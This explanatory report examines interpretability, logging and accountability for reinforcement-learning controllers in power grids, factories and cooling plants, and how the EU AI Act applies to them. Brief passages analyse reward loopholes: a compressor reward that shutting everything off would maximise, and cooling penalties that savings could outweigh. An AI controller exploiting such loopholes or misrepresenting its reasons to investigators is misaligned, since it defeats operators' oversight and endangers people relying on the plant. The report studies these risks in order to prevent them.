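A tree that always did nothing would agree with the network in 95% of the records and fail whenever it mattered. In the weighted sample it is wrong 61% of the time, so the fitting program adds branches. The result might be:

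- **Line A at 90% or below:** do nothing.
- **Line A above 90%, substation 3 joined:** split substation 3.
- **Line A above 90%, substation 3 already split:** disconnect line B.

An operator can check this tree in a minute. She might notice that it never tests whether line C is out for maintenance. Splitting substation 3 while line C is out could cut off a town, so an engineer could then add that test at the top.

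Bastani and colleagues repaired a tree in this way. They distilled a network that played a simplified version of the video game Pong into a tree of 31 nodes (tests and outcomes). Using verification software, they found that the paddle could miss when the ball started near the edge of the screen. They added one test at the top of the tree and then used the software to prove that the tree never loses. The original network did not have this fault, so distillation had introduced it, but nobody could say whether the network had others.

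Weighting the situations also makes trees smaller. On the Atari version of Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while an earlier method without the weights needed 7,967. A tree for a simulated running robot still had 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to follow, and scored slightly less than its network. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) states that they perform poorly when they approximate the network badly.

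### A grid policy distilled into a tree

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) applied distillation to the 14-substation grid. They trained a PPO network with 219 possible actions, recorded what it did when a line was above 85% of its limit, and fitted a decision tree to these records once, without VIPER's repeated rounds. The tree had 100 leaves, the maximum they allowed, and reaching a leaf took up to 18 tests. They also trained a random forest, which combines 100 larger trees.

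| Controller | Same action as the network | Three-week tests completed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | | 3 |
| PPO network | | 37 |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 59 |
| Random forest | 63.3% | 59 |

The tree outperformed the network it imitated. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that this was partly because the network was not fully trained and still chose somewhat randomly between actions, whereas the tree always chooses the same action in the same situation. The result is therefore only weak evidence that distillation would improve a well-trained network.

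The tree first tests which busbar a certain element is connected to. One leaf near the top covers 89.6% of the samples and leads to a rearrangement of substation 8, while most of the smaller leaves nearby lead to a rearrangement of substation 3. An operator can therefore study these two rearrangements in advance and know most of what the controller will do. But she cannot learn from these tests which line has a problem or why the rearrangement would help.

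The tree also does not faithfully explain the network. When Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled each input to see how much each controller depended on it, the network relied mainly on line loadings and the tree on busbar connections. The tree is the actual decision rule only if it is the installed controller. A company that installed the network and showed investigators the tree would be giving them the wrong reasons.

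Relying on connections is also risky because the same connections can occur with very different power flows. In one test the tree completed the three weeks but briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds therefore recommend blocking dangerous actions with separate checks and falling back on cautious operation in unfamiliar conditions.

### Reward decomposition and critical states

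Reward decomposition leaves the controller in place and shows what it expects to gain from an action. RL2Grid's reward adds up three parts, for survival, line loading and cost, so a controller could estimate the value of each separately:

Q(s,a) = Q_survival(s,a) + Q_loading(s,a) + Q_cost(s,a)

Suppose the estimates are 80, −5 and 0 for a switch and 82, −2 and −12 for redispatch. The totals are 75 and 68, so the controller switches. The operator can see that it does so only because switching is cheaper, and may decide that the extra safety of redispatch is worth paying for.

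Marchesini and colleagues plotted line margins, overloads and changes to the grid separately during training, though they did not split the values in this way. The plots showed that controllers trained under explicit safety constraints overloaded lines more severely than the others.

A critical-state summary shows people the situations in which the choice of action matters most, so that they don't have to watch weeks of routine operation. VIPER's weights could be used to select these situations, but the weights come from the controller's own estimates. If those estimates wrongly rate a dangerous situation as harmless, it gets a low weight and is left out of the summary.

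### What grid operators use in 2026

In live operation, operators generally change grid connections manually, based on past practice (Marchesini et al., 2025). The calculations behind these decisions are more automated. The Dutch grid operator TenneT put a system called ReFlow into production in March 2026 (LF Energy, 2026). ReFlow checks grid security with conventional simulation.

Some operators also receive advice from software. TenneT's GridOptions, which Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe in *GridOptions Tool*, recommends switching actions for nine substations the evening before they are needed. It searches through simulated power flows and uses no reinforcement learning. Elia Group, which runs grids in Belgium and Germany, has developed a genetic algorithm that randomly changes and combines candidate solutions and keeps the best. In May 2026, planners at two European operators were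 evaluating it. Britain's operator, NESO, is at an earlier stage. In its *Network Topology Optimisation* project, NESO expects such advice to become an essential part of daily operations, but the project's closing report, NESO (2025), covers only a discovery phase and a plan for moving from research to operations.

The learned controllers described above ran in simulation. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) comes closest to a control-room tool, with a demonstration that recommends switching actions in less than a second, checks whether the grid would survive further failures, and leaves the decision to the operator.

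Fast recommendations are of limited use if operators don't have time to understand them. The developers of GridOptions found that a new set of unfamiliar strategies every day could overload the staff, so they deployed a fixed shortlist, to be updated perhaps once a month after discussion with operators. In *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations*, Bastianel, Ergun and Roald (2026) consider real-time optimisation impractical for operators and likewise propose selecting a few arrangements in advance, for different wind and load conditions.

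### Simulation instead of explanation

An operator considering a proposal to split a substation mainly wants to know what will happen if she accepts it. Software can calculate the new flow on every line, then repeat the calculation with each important component out of service. The result does not depend on whether the proposal came from a neural network, a genetic algorithm or a colleague. A bank deciding whether to grant a loan has no comparable way to simulate whether the applicant will repay.

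Elia's program measures the remaining problem as

overload = Σ over lines of max(0, highest flow after any single failure − limit)

In one case this was 2,637 megawatts before any switching. The best solution reduced it to 905 megawatts with two disconnections and two substation splits, while another reached 918 with the disconnections alone. Westerbeck and colleagues expect operators to prefer the second, because the difference barely exceeds normal forecast errors and every extra switch adds risk. The operator can choose between them without knowing how the program found either solution.

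There is little evidence that explanations of the controller itself would help operators. Butt and Schäfer (2024) argue in *Why Reinforcement Learning in Energy Systems Needs Explanations* that operators need convincing before they act. They propose research on explanations but do not test any on operators. GridOptions shows operators the simulated line loadings and the number of substations to change. Its developers say that this design, and the operators' involvement in it, helped win their trust, but they did not run a controlled comparison.

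*Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues, 2026) describes how interviewers showed operators proposed grid arrangements and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" The answers yielded requirements about the effects of switching, such as avoiding new overloads, keeping voltages safe, limiting the number of switches and coordinating with neighbouring grids. The interviews did not test whether an explanation would have changed an operator's mind.

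The reliability of a simulation depends on its model. Elia's program first screens hundreds of thousands of arrangements with a simplified calculation, then checks the promising ones with a full calculation. In one case, only 16.9% of the candidates passed the full calculation. About a quarter made overloads worse, and for many others the calculation found no solution, possibly because the voltage would have collapsed. The full calculation also leaves out short circuits and the grid's behaviour in the seconds after a switch, so an operator needs to know which checks the software has done.

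In some emergencies there is no time to review a simulation. Butt and Schäfer suggest reinforcement learning for stabilising voltage and frequency when people are too slow. Engineers would then have to check the whole policy beforehand. A decision tree would help here because software can verify it much faster than a neural network. Bastani and colleagues measured how far the input to a Pong-playing policy could change before its action changed. Each measurement took less than 3 seconds for a tree. For a network, four took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes, and a fifth had not finished after an hour.

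### Accountability across the life cycle

Volkova, Anapyanova and colleagues (2024) propose a way to hold people accountable for AI in power grids in *Being Accountable is Smart*. Their definition of an accountable service has three parts:

- Its developers follow rules made for the energy sector and assign clear responsibilities.
- From planning onwards, they trace how each step affects the outputs, record decisions and the people responsible, and keep the data accessible.
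- During operation, someone monitors the service and can see how design choices affect its results.

They want the EU to build this into rules for the sector, because they consider the AI Act's definition of a safety component too narrow for grid control.

The proposal lists risks and remedies for each stage of development. For example, a simulated copy of a grid may oversimplify it, so developers should record the copy's assumptions. Whoever supplies the copy becomes one of the responsible parties. Artificial data may leave out rare events, a serious omission when the controller is meant to prevent blackouts. Developers should also keep the original data after the service ends so that investigators can examine its influence on an incident.

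Volkova and colleagues deliberately leave explainability out of the definition. They argue that simplifying a model tends to reduce its performance, and that complexity is acceptable if developers control the risks. Their argument is reasonable for advice that operators can simulate before acting on it, but less convincing for an emergency controller that acts alone. Dmitruka and Freivalds's tree also shows that a simpler model need not perform worse, at least on a small grid.

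The proposal covers data collection, preparation and training in detail but leaves planning and operation to later work, and its checklists mostly suit models that learn from labelled data. A grid controller also depends on its reward, its permitted actions and any hand-written rules around it. In the simulations, the choice of reward and the waiting rule both made a large difference to survival, so an investigator would need records of these choices at least as much as records of the training data.

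## Learned controllers in factories, cooling plants and buildings

The learned grid controllers ran only in simulation, but one learned controller has operated valves at a chemical plant in Japan for more than four years. Others have controlled cooling in data centres and large buildings. Nearly all of them are meant to save energy, and staff can switch them off and return to conventional control. Researchers have also applied explanation tools to industrial controllers, though mostly to controllers that have not yet run a real machine.

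### Compressed air in a tool factory

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained a controller for a tool manufacturer's compressed air supply. The factory has three 30-kilowatt compressors, two of which can vary their speed, and about five cubic metres of storage. Every five seconds the controller receives the tank pressure, a forecast of demand and each compressor's current output, and sets new outputs. It should meet demand at the lowest adequate pressure, because compressing air further takes more electricity. The reward is

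R = −(electricity cost + pressure penalty + switching penalty)

pressure penalty = α · max(0, p / p_ref − 1)

Here p is the tank pressure, p_ref is the reference pressure and α sets the size of the penalty. The switching penalty applies when the fixed-speed compressor starts and stops more often than its manufacturer allows.

The printed formula penalises pressure above the reference but not below it. A controller could therefore turn off every compressor, leave the factory without air and receive the highest possible reward, 0. The trained controller raises output when pressure falls, so the training program probably contained something that the formula omits. Anyone investigating a failure would need that program.

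The team built a simulation from two weeks of factory measurements, trained the controller in it and tested it on recorded demand. On one representative day, the trained controller used about 4% less energy than the installed one, whose logic is proprietary, and kept the pressure below the system's 8-bar limit. It did not run the real compressors. One day is weak evidence for such a small saving, and a modest error in the simulation could account for all of it.

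### Three checks on the compressor controller

Input perturbation means giving the policy hand-made situations and looking at what it does. Bezold and colleagues fixed the pressure at five values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar and raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. At the lower pressures, the output rose with demand and jumped where another compressor started.

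This check could expose a badly wrong policy, such as one that shut down as demand rose. However, four of the five pressures were at or above the 8-bar limit, so the check hardly covered low pressure, which the printed reward neglects. The network also keeps a memory between steps, so a test of single situations can't show how it would behave after an hour of heavy demand.

For the gradient check, the team averaged the absolute slope of the output with respect to each input over 800 random situations. Pressure had the largest average in every configuration, usually followed by the nearest demand forecast. Because absolute slopes omit the sign, a policy that raised output when the pressure was already too high would get the same score as one that lowered it, so this check alone could not expose the mistake.

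SHAP produced largely the same ranking, and its plots also showed that low pressure pushed output up and high pressure pushed it down. The team applied SHAP to the compressors' total output, so the scores can't show whether the policy divides the work badly, for example by wearing out one compressor while another stands idle.

Bezold and colleagues also ran SHAP on a controller that had barely begun training. SHAP ranked one compressor's current output as the most important input, ahead of pressure, and an engineer would have found that ranking suspicious. But SHAP also ranked that input above the demand forecast in the fully trained controller for the same set-up, while the gradient check did not. The team concluded that attributions are informative only once a policy performs reasonably well. If so, engineers can't use attributions to establish that it does, and have to rely on perturbation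 tests and measured performance instead.

### Decision trees for heating, cooling and a battery

Another possible check is to make a readable copy of the controller. Stobert, Ranzau and colleagues, in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization*, tried this at the Technical University of Darmstadt on a simulated factory energy supply with a boiler, a heat pump, a chiller and other equipment. They fitted decision trees to a year of decisions by a conventional controller and by a learned one, then used the trees to control the simulated equipment.

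| Controller | Cost over the training year |
|---|---|
| Conventional rules | 31,648 |
| Tree copying the conventional rules | about 32,000 |
| Learned controller | 25,322 |
| Tree copying the learned controller, at most 10 levels deep | 222,590 |
| Tree copying the learned controller, 39 levels deep | 159,775 |

The method correctly recovered the conventional rules, so it works when there are simple rules to find. The learned controller cost a fifth less to run than those rules, but even its largest single-tree copy cost six times as much to run as the learned controller itself.

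Separate trees for each machine and each month helped at first, matching the learned controller's costs exactly in six months of the training year. In a different year, their costs were seven times the controller's. Stobert and colleagues blame overfitting, meaning that the trees had memorised the training year. Another likely cause is that the trees learned only from situations the original controller had encountered, which VIPER's repeated rounds are designed to avoid.

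Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, used recorded data from a campus office building with solar panels and a battery. Their best controller earned €568 more than the existing control in the test period, compared with €29 more for a decision tree at most five levels deep, fitted to that controller's decisions. They suggest installing the tree if the owner wants a transparent system, since it still beats the existing control. The owner would then have the rule that actually makes the decisions, but would give up 95% of the gain.

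Bezold and colleagues also rejected SHAP as unsuitable for reinforcement learning, arguing that its scores are unstable when decisions depend on sequences of states and actions. They did not test this, and Beechey and colleagues' work suggests that whether the objection holds depends on which quantity SHAP divides among the inputs. Bezold and colleagues asked only what moved the output in a given situation. SHAP can address that question, though with the same weaknesses it has in other applications.

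Butt and colleagues retrained the controller with one input removed at a time. Without humidity, profit fell from €568 to €32.50, almost as low as without the electricity price. Humidity may indicate solar output, or that training run may have gone badly. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because retraining produces a different controller from the one that needs explaining.

### Cooling data centres and large buildings

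The best-known industrial deployment began in 2016, when Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data centre operators. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system's successor, which adjusts the equipment directly every five minutes. Gamble and Gao reported a saving of 12% at launch and around 30% after nine months.

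The eight safety mechanisms listed for the data centre's AI system do not include an explanation tool. The AI discards low-confidence actions, and the data centre's own control system checks each command against local limits. If the AI breaks a constraint, control switches to a neutral state. Operators can return to conventional rules at any time.

Google reported these savings itself and gave little detail on how it measured them. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted an earlier claim of 40% savings for lacking peer review and reproducibility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have been a form of predictive control.

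*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a related system in much more detail. DeepMind and Google tested it with Trane, which makes building controls, on a university campus and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. At each site, the learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller ran on alternate days for three months. The team discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

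Its reward was simply minus the energy used. Comfort and equipment protection came from 59 limits on actions and 24 on measurements. At each step the program considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings, and ten neural networks predicted the results. A combination survived only if, for every limited measurement,

μ + α·σ ≤ u

Here μ is the average prediction, σ is the spread among the networks, u is the limit and α was 1. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F. An average prediction of 44.3°F passes if the spread is 0.5°F, because the sum is 44.8°F, but fails if the spread is 1°F, because the sum is then 45.3°F.

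This filter depends on the accuracy of the predictions, but early versions of the networks often ignored the actions altogether. Trane's rules had kept many settings constant, so a network could score well on the usual error measure by predicting energy use from weather and demand alone.

The team found the fault with sensitivity tests. In each test they changed one setting, such as the number of chillers running, and compared the predicted effect with what experts and past data led them to expect. A combined score over a few dozen such relationships became the main criterion for deploying a new version. The interpretability technique therefore affected what ran in a real building, but engineers used it for debugging, not to explain decisions to operators.

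Replaying a decision from this system would take careful records, because the networks retrained every day and the controller explored in 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times a day. The controller also learned to compensate for faulty sensors. In one case a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe, so the controller set the chiller to 47°F to get water at the 45°F limit. That setting would look like a violation in the log to anyone without the calibration records. If a technician had then corrected the chiller's sensor, the learned adjustment would have been wrong until the networks had learned from new data.

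Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report 2,000 hours of experiments in a commercial data centre. Their controller learned from historical records and saved 14% to 21% of the cooling energy without breaking any safety or operating limit. Its reward includes a temperature penalty for every sensor in the aisles that supply the servers with cold air:

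penalty = β · ln(1 + e^(T − ρ))

T is the temperature, ρ is the threshold and β is a weight. With β at 1, the penalty is 0.05 at three degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 3.05 at three degrees above. It rises smoothly, so a large enough energy saving could in principle outweigh a breach. No breach occurred in the experiments, but this kind of reward discourages overheating without ruling it out.

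### The distillation column in Yokkaichi

The longest-running case is at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that makes butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators had to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automation had not been able to do this. The control systems company Yokogawa trained a controller on a plant simulator, and engineers checked the controller's behaviour against plant data and their own knowledge. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted.

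Yokogawa (2022) then announced that the AI had run the column by itself for 35 days. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted it. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support, nobody had to take over during those 35 days and no product fell outside its specification. Over the following year, the controller used about 40% less steam than manual control had. It has since run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without problems related to the model.

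The plant kept its alarms and the interlocks that automatically block dangerous actions, and added fixed limits on what the AI could do. ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

Yokogawa has since installed several cooperating controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents at Fadhili* (2025) reports that use of steam and amine (the chemical that removes acid gases) initially fell by 10% to 15% and power use by about 5%, though a detailed evaluation was still under way. These controllers were also trained on a simulator and rely on the plant's existing safety functions.

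### Why operators accepted the controllers

Stobert and colleagues attribute the small number of real installations to a lack of interpretability, but the deployments suggest that this obstacle is less serious than they think. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say they had no worries because they had safety instrumentation and could go back to normal control. But during the 35 days, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They became comfortable with it as it kept working.

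The engineers in Yokkaichi sent the model back for more training if they found its behaviour hard to explain. They judged this from its actions and their knowledge of distillation. Neither account mentions SHAP or a decision tree.

Overall, trials, fallback controls and safety layers seem to have mattered more than formal explanations. The evidence is biased, since it comes mostly from suppliers and satisfied customers. A plant that rejected a controller because nobody could explain it would be unlikely to publicize the decision. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) also finds that evidence from deployments lags behind the algorithms.

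*LC-Opt* (2025), which presents a simulator for liquid-cooled supercomputers, proposes an even more cautious start in "shadow mode", where the learned controller receives live data but the system only logs its decisions and compares them with those of the existing controls. This produces a useful record before the AI can do any damage, but it can't show how the plant would have responded to the AI's decisions.

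### Functional safety and IEC 61508

Engineers treat running a process efficiently and preventing an explosion as separate jobs. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU, 2024) illustrates explosion prevention with a pressure vessel. Sensors measure the pressure, a safety controller applies a simple if-then rule, and a valve shuts off the flow. This is a safety function, and the international standard IEC 61508 sets out how to make safety functions reliable.

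The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that acts only rarely, SIL 1 allows it to fail up to one in ten times the plant needs it, SIL 2 up to one in 100, and SIL 3 up to one in 1,000. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the 2010 edition does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and neither recommends nor discourages it at SIL 1.

The evidence is hard to produce. Traditional assessment assumes that only hardware fails at random and that software failures come from design errors. *Safe machines* (2021), from KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety standards, argues that this assumption no longer holds for most machine learning. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* adds that a deep learning system is too complex to describe in full, which makes it hard to evaluate completely.

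Testing alone is a poor substitute. By the 3/n rule used for the Tempe classifier, a controller would have to handle about 3,000 realistic emergencies without a failure to support a claim that it fails in at most one in 1,000. Testing would have to start again after every retraining, which happened daily with the Trane controller.

It is easier to leave the AI outside the safety function than to put it inside. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, covers both arrangements. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, considers it an open question how anyone can verify machine learning inside a safety function. Similarly, iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment to the railway industry's software standard that would acknowledge the potential of AI in areas that are not safety-critical.

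Keeping the shutdown system separate from the optimiser lets engineers inspect and test a simple shutdown rule even though the optimiser is opaque. The optimiser can still affect safety by changing how often the shutdown is needed. Suppose the shutdown fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the pressure reaches the limit once in ten years under conventional control, an accident should happen about once in 1,000 years. A learned controller might save energy by running closer to the limit and reach it every year. Accidents would then be ten times as likely, even with the same safety system. Operators should therefore record every activation of the shutdown and compare the rate with the one engineers originally assumed.

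### Wear, waste and badly chosen rewards

Safety functions respond to dangerous events, not to gradual wear such as a chiller failing after five years instead of ten, and rewards often omit this wear too. The reward for the office battery includes electricity costs and a penalty for impossible actions, but not the wear from charging and discharging. Some of the €568 the controller earned may therefore have come from shortening the battery's life. Bezold and colleagues penalise excessive switching of the fixed-speed compressor, but include no equivalent penalty for the other two compressors.

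The Trane controller's networks forecast only 15 minutes ahead, too short a time to predict wear. The team therefore used a written rule to decide how many chillers to run, with a limit of one start or stop every two hours, and gave the AI no control over the order in which the chillers took turns. An investigator asking why a chiller failed early would learn more from these rules and the number of starts than from the networks.

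Waste is harder to notice because nothing breaks. The 40% steam saving in Yokkaichi is relative to manual control before the AI took over. Equipment and operating conditions may have changed since then, so the figure can't show how much steam the AI saves today. The plant could find out by returning to manual control on some days, as the Trane trials alternated controllers, but it would lose some of the savings.

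If a customer complained about a batch of rubber months after production, the plant would have to match laboratory results with valve movements and the model version in use at the time. Yokkaichi's staff say they can return to the current model if a new one performs poorly, which implies that they keep it. The published accounts do not describe how long the plant keeps older versions or its logs.

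Such losses would usually lead to a dispute between the owner and the supplier over what the owner had asked for. The Trane trials show how unclear that can be. The facility managers could easily tell when a particular situation was unacceptable, but had never had to list every constraint in advance. Some of the agreed limits conflicted and left the controller with no permitted action, and the team relaxed others after seeing that Trane's own rules broke them.

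Each site had a configuration file with the objective, the permitted actions and the constraints. Dated copies of that file, with a note of who approved each change, would settle much of such a dispute without anyone having to interpret the networks. The owner may have to ask for these records in the contract, because the EU AI Act's logging duties may not apply to a controller that only saves energy.

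## The EU AI Act: which systems must keep logs and be interpretable

The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs, human oversight and outputs that users can interpret, but only for high-risk systems. These include AI that scores people's credit and AI used as a safety component in the electricity supply. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 at the earliest. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which will probably exclude most software that only saves energy.

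### What providers and deployers must do

The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells a controller to a grid operator, the company is the provider and the operator is the deployer.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
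| 13 | Provider | Make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and supply instructions |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can monitor it, override its output and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, have competent people oversee the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
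| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role in a decision, and the decision's main elements, to a person it significantly affects |

The logs must help people recognise when a system may be dangerous or has changed substantially, and help the provider and deployer monitor it in use. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition on street cameras. Those systems must record when they were used, which database they searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The provider of a grid controller, for example, must decide which events to record.

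Logs must be kept for at least six months, and for a period that suits the system's purpose. A claimant may need them much later, as the plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* did. Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years, and it must describe what the system is designed to optimise for. Someone who investigates after a year might therefore find a description of the controller's reward but no record of what the controller did during the incident.

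After a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This should make it easier for an investigator to get the version of the system needed for a replay.

### Interpretable outputs without a required method

One reason the European Commission gives for regulating AI, on its introductory page *AI Act*, is that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. But none of the six articles names an interpretability method or requires anyone to understand how a model works internally.

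Article 13 requires only that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Suppose a grid tool gives line A a risk score of 0.9. The operator can interpret the score without knowing how the network calculated it if the manual explains that about 90 of every 100 lines with this score exceed their limit within ten minutes. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system has no such ability could argue that this requirement does not apply.

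Article 14 comes closest to requiring an interpretability method. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". Such tools could include SHAP, a counterfactual explanation, a decision tree or, for a grid, a simulation of the power flows. The article does not require evidence that the tool is faithful. Some saliency maps have highlighted a watermark whether or not the network relied on it. If a provider supplied maps like these, an authority would have to decide whether anyone could use them to interpret the output "correctly".

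Leaving the method open is reasonable, because no existing method is reliable enough to write into law. But it also means a company can't tell from the Act whether its explanations are good enough.

Article 86 gives individuals a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. This right can cover a decision that a person made using the system's output, whereas the GDPR right in CK's case is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. It also excludes critical infrastructure, so a family that loses its heating because of a grid controller's mistake can't use it to find out why.

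### A log entry for a grid controller

Suppose a learned controller splits substation 3 to relieve line A, and a town loses power because line C is out for maintenance. A useful log entry for the switch might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 January 2029, 17:42:05 |
| Event | Switching action without human approval |
| Controller | Version 4.2, with a checksum of the saved file |
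| Settings | Permitted-action list 17, approved by the operations manager on 3 December |
| Main inputs | Line A at 94% of its limit; line C in service (reading from 09:10) |
| All inputs | 412 readings, saved with the entry |
| Estimated values | Split substation 3: 88; do nothing: 61; disconnect line B: 57 |
| Random exploration | Off |
| Safety check | Passed, using the same readings |
| Result | Switch confirmed at 17:42:07 |
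| Human intervention | Operator reversed the switch at 17:49:30 |

An investigator could tell from this entry that the controller acted without approval, that it was not exploring, and that its reading for line C was more than eight hours old. The safety check used the same old reading, so it did not protect against this error. The operator took more than seven minutes to reverse the switch, which raises a separate question about the alarms and staffing in the control room.

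The investigator could also replay the decision by loading version 4.2, marking line C as out of service, leaving the other 411 readings unchanged and running the controller again. If the controller did not act on substation 3 this time, the decision had depended on the old reading. If it still chose the split, she would rerun the safety check with the corrected reading to see whether the check would have blocked the action.

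The estimated values show what the controller predicted for each action, but not why. The entry also can't show whether engineers had trained the controller on outdated readings, or why the operations manager approved a list that allowed the split. Those answers would have to come from the training and design records.

Article 12 does not clearly require this much detail, so a provider might record only alarms and switching actions and argue that this is enough. The cost of storage would be a weak reason to record less. A controller that decides every five minutes makes about 53,000 decisions in six months. Saving all 412 readings for each decision, at eight bytes per reading, would take about 175 megabytes.

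### New dates and a narrower definition

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, amended the AI Act. It changed when the six articles in the first table apply and which systems they apply to, but not their text.

A system can become high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists uses, such as credit scoring, recruitment and safety components in critical infrastructure. Annex I lists laws on products such as lifts, medical devices and pressure equipment. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess such products before sale. Some product laws let manufacturers assess a product themselves if they follow official standards, but doing so does not change the classification.

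| Route | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III (uses) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I (products) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The right in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, the EU postponed the rules that make a system high-risk, so the right may have little practical effect before December 2027.

Systems put on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling new units of the same model. A grid controller installed in November 2027 could therefore run for years without the required logs. The exemption is less clear for a controller that retrains every day, as the one in the Trane trials did, because someone would have to decide whether retraining is a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August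 2030, even if their design has not changed.

The Act defines a safety component as a part that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The amendment adds that a part fulfils a safety function if its *intended purpose* is to prevent or mitigate such risks. Two new paragraphs deal with systems that have other purposes:

- **Article 6(1a)** excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
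- **Article 6(1b)** brings a system back in if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

Calling a system an optimiser is therefore not enough to exclude it. The chapter on products in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving fuel is not a safety function, but the AI is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. AI that only adjusts heating schedules to a household's habits is not a safety component if the worst result is discomfort or a higher bill.

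The new wording leaves it unclear whether damage to property counts. The definition covers danger to "persons or property", while Article 6(1b) mentions only "health and safety". On a literal reading, Article 6(1a) would exclude an optimiser that could wreck a compressor without hurting anyone, and Article 6(1b) would not bring it back in. A court might instead read "health and safety" as shorthand for danger to "persons or property".

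### Separate rules for machinery

The amendment also moved machinery to the part of Annex I that already contained cars and aircraft. The AI Act's requirements apply to high-risk AI in these products only through the law for each type of product, which has to incorporate them.

For machinery, the Commission must add requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation through secondary legislation that applies by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on logging, transparency and human oversight, and the provider's duty to keep logs. They need not reflect the deployer's duties in Article 26, so a factory might have no equivalent duty to keep a machine's logs, even if they are stored on the factory's own computers.

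The Machinery Regulation has its own logging rules, which apply from January 2027. Where self-learning software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, which must remain available for a year. A log of safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. Both periods are longer than the AI Act's minimum, but the records are only for showing authorities that the machine complies, and the rules do not give an injured worker access to them.

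### A demand forecaster

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) contain examples for electricity. To be high-risk, a system must be a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply. It must also be intended for an organisation that a member state has identified as a "critical entity" under a separate EU law on essential services. The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls these conditions a "narrow gateway" in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

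A national grid operator is likely to be a critical entity, but a smaller company may not be. The draft acknowledges that an operator may not want to tell suppliers its status. The operator can instead write the high-risk requirements into the contract without giving the reason.

According to the draft, a system that forecasts electricity demand to optimise the grid is outside the high-risk category because the core safety functions are separate. The draft also excludes AI that forecasts grid imbalances, for instance over 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that faulty forecasts could mislead grid staff and traders, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it finds no direct link between the system and potential harm.

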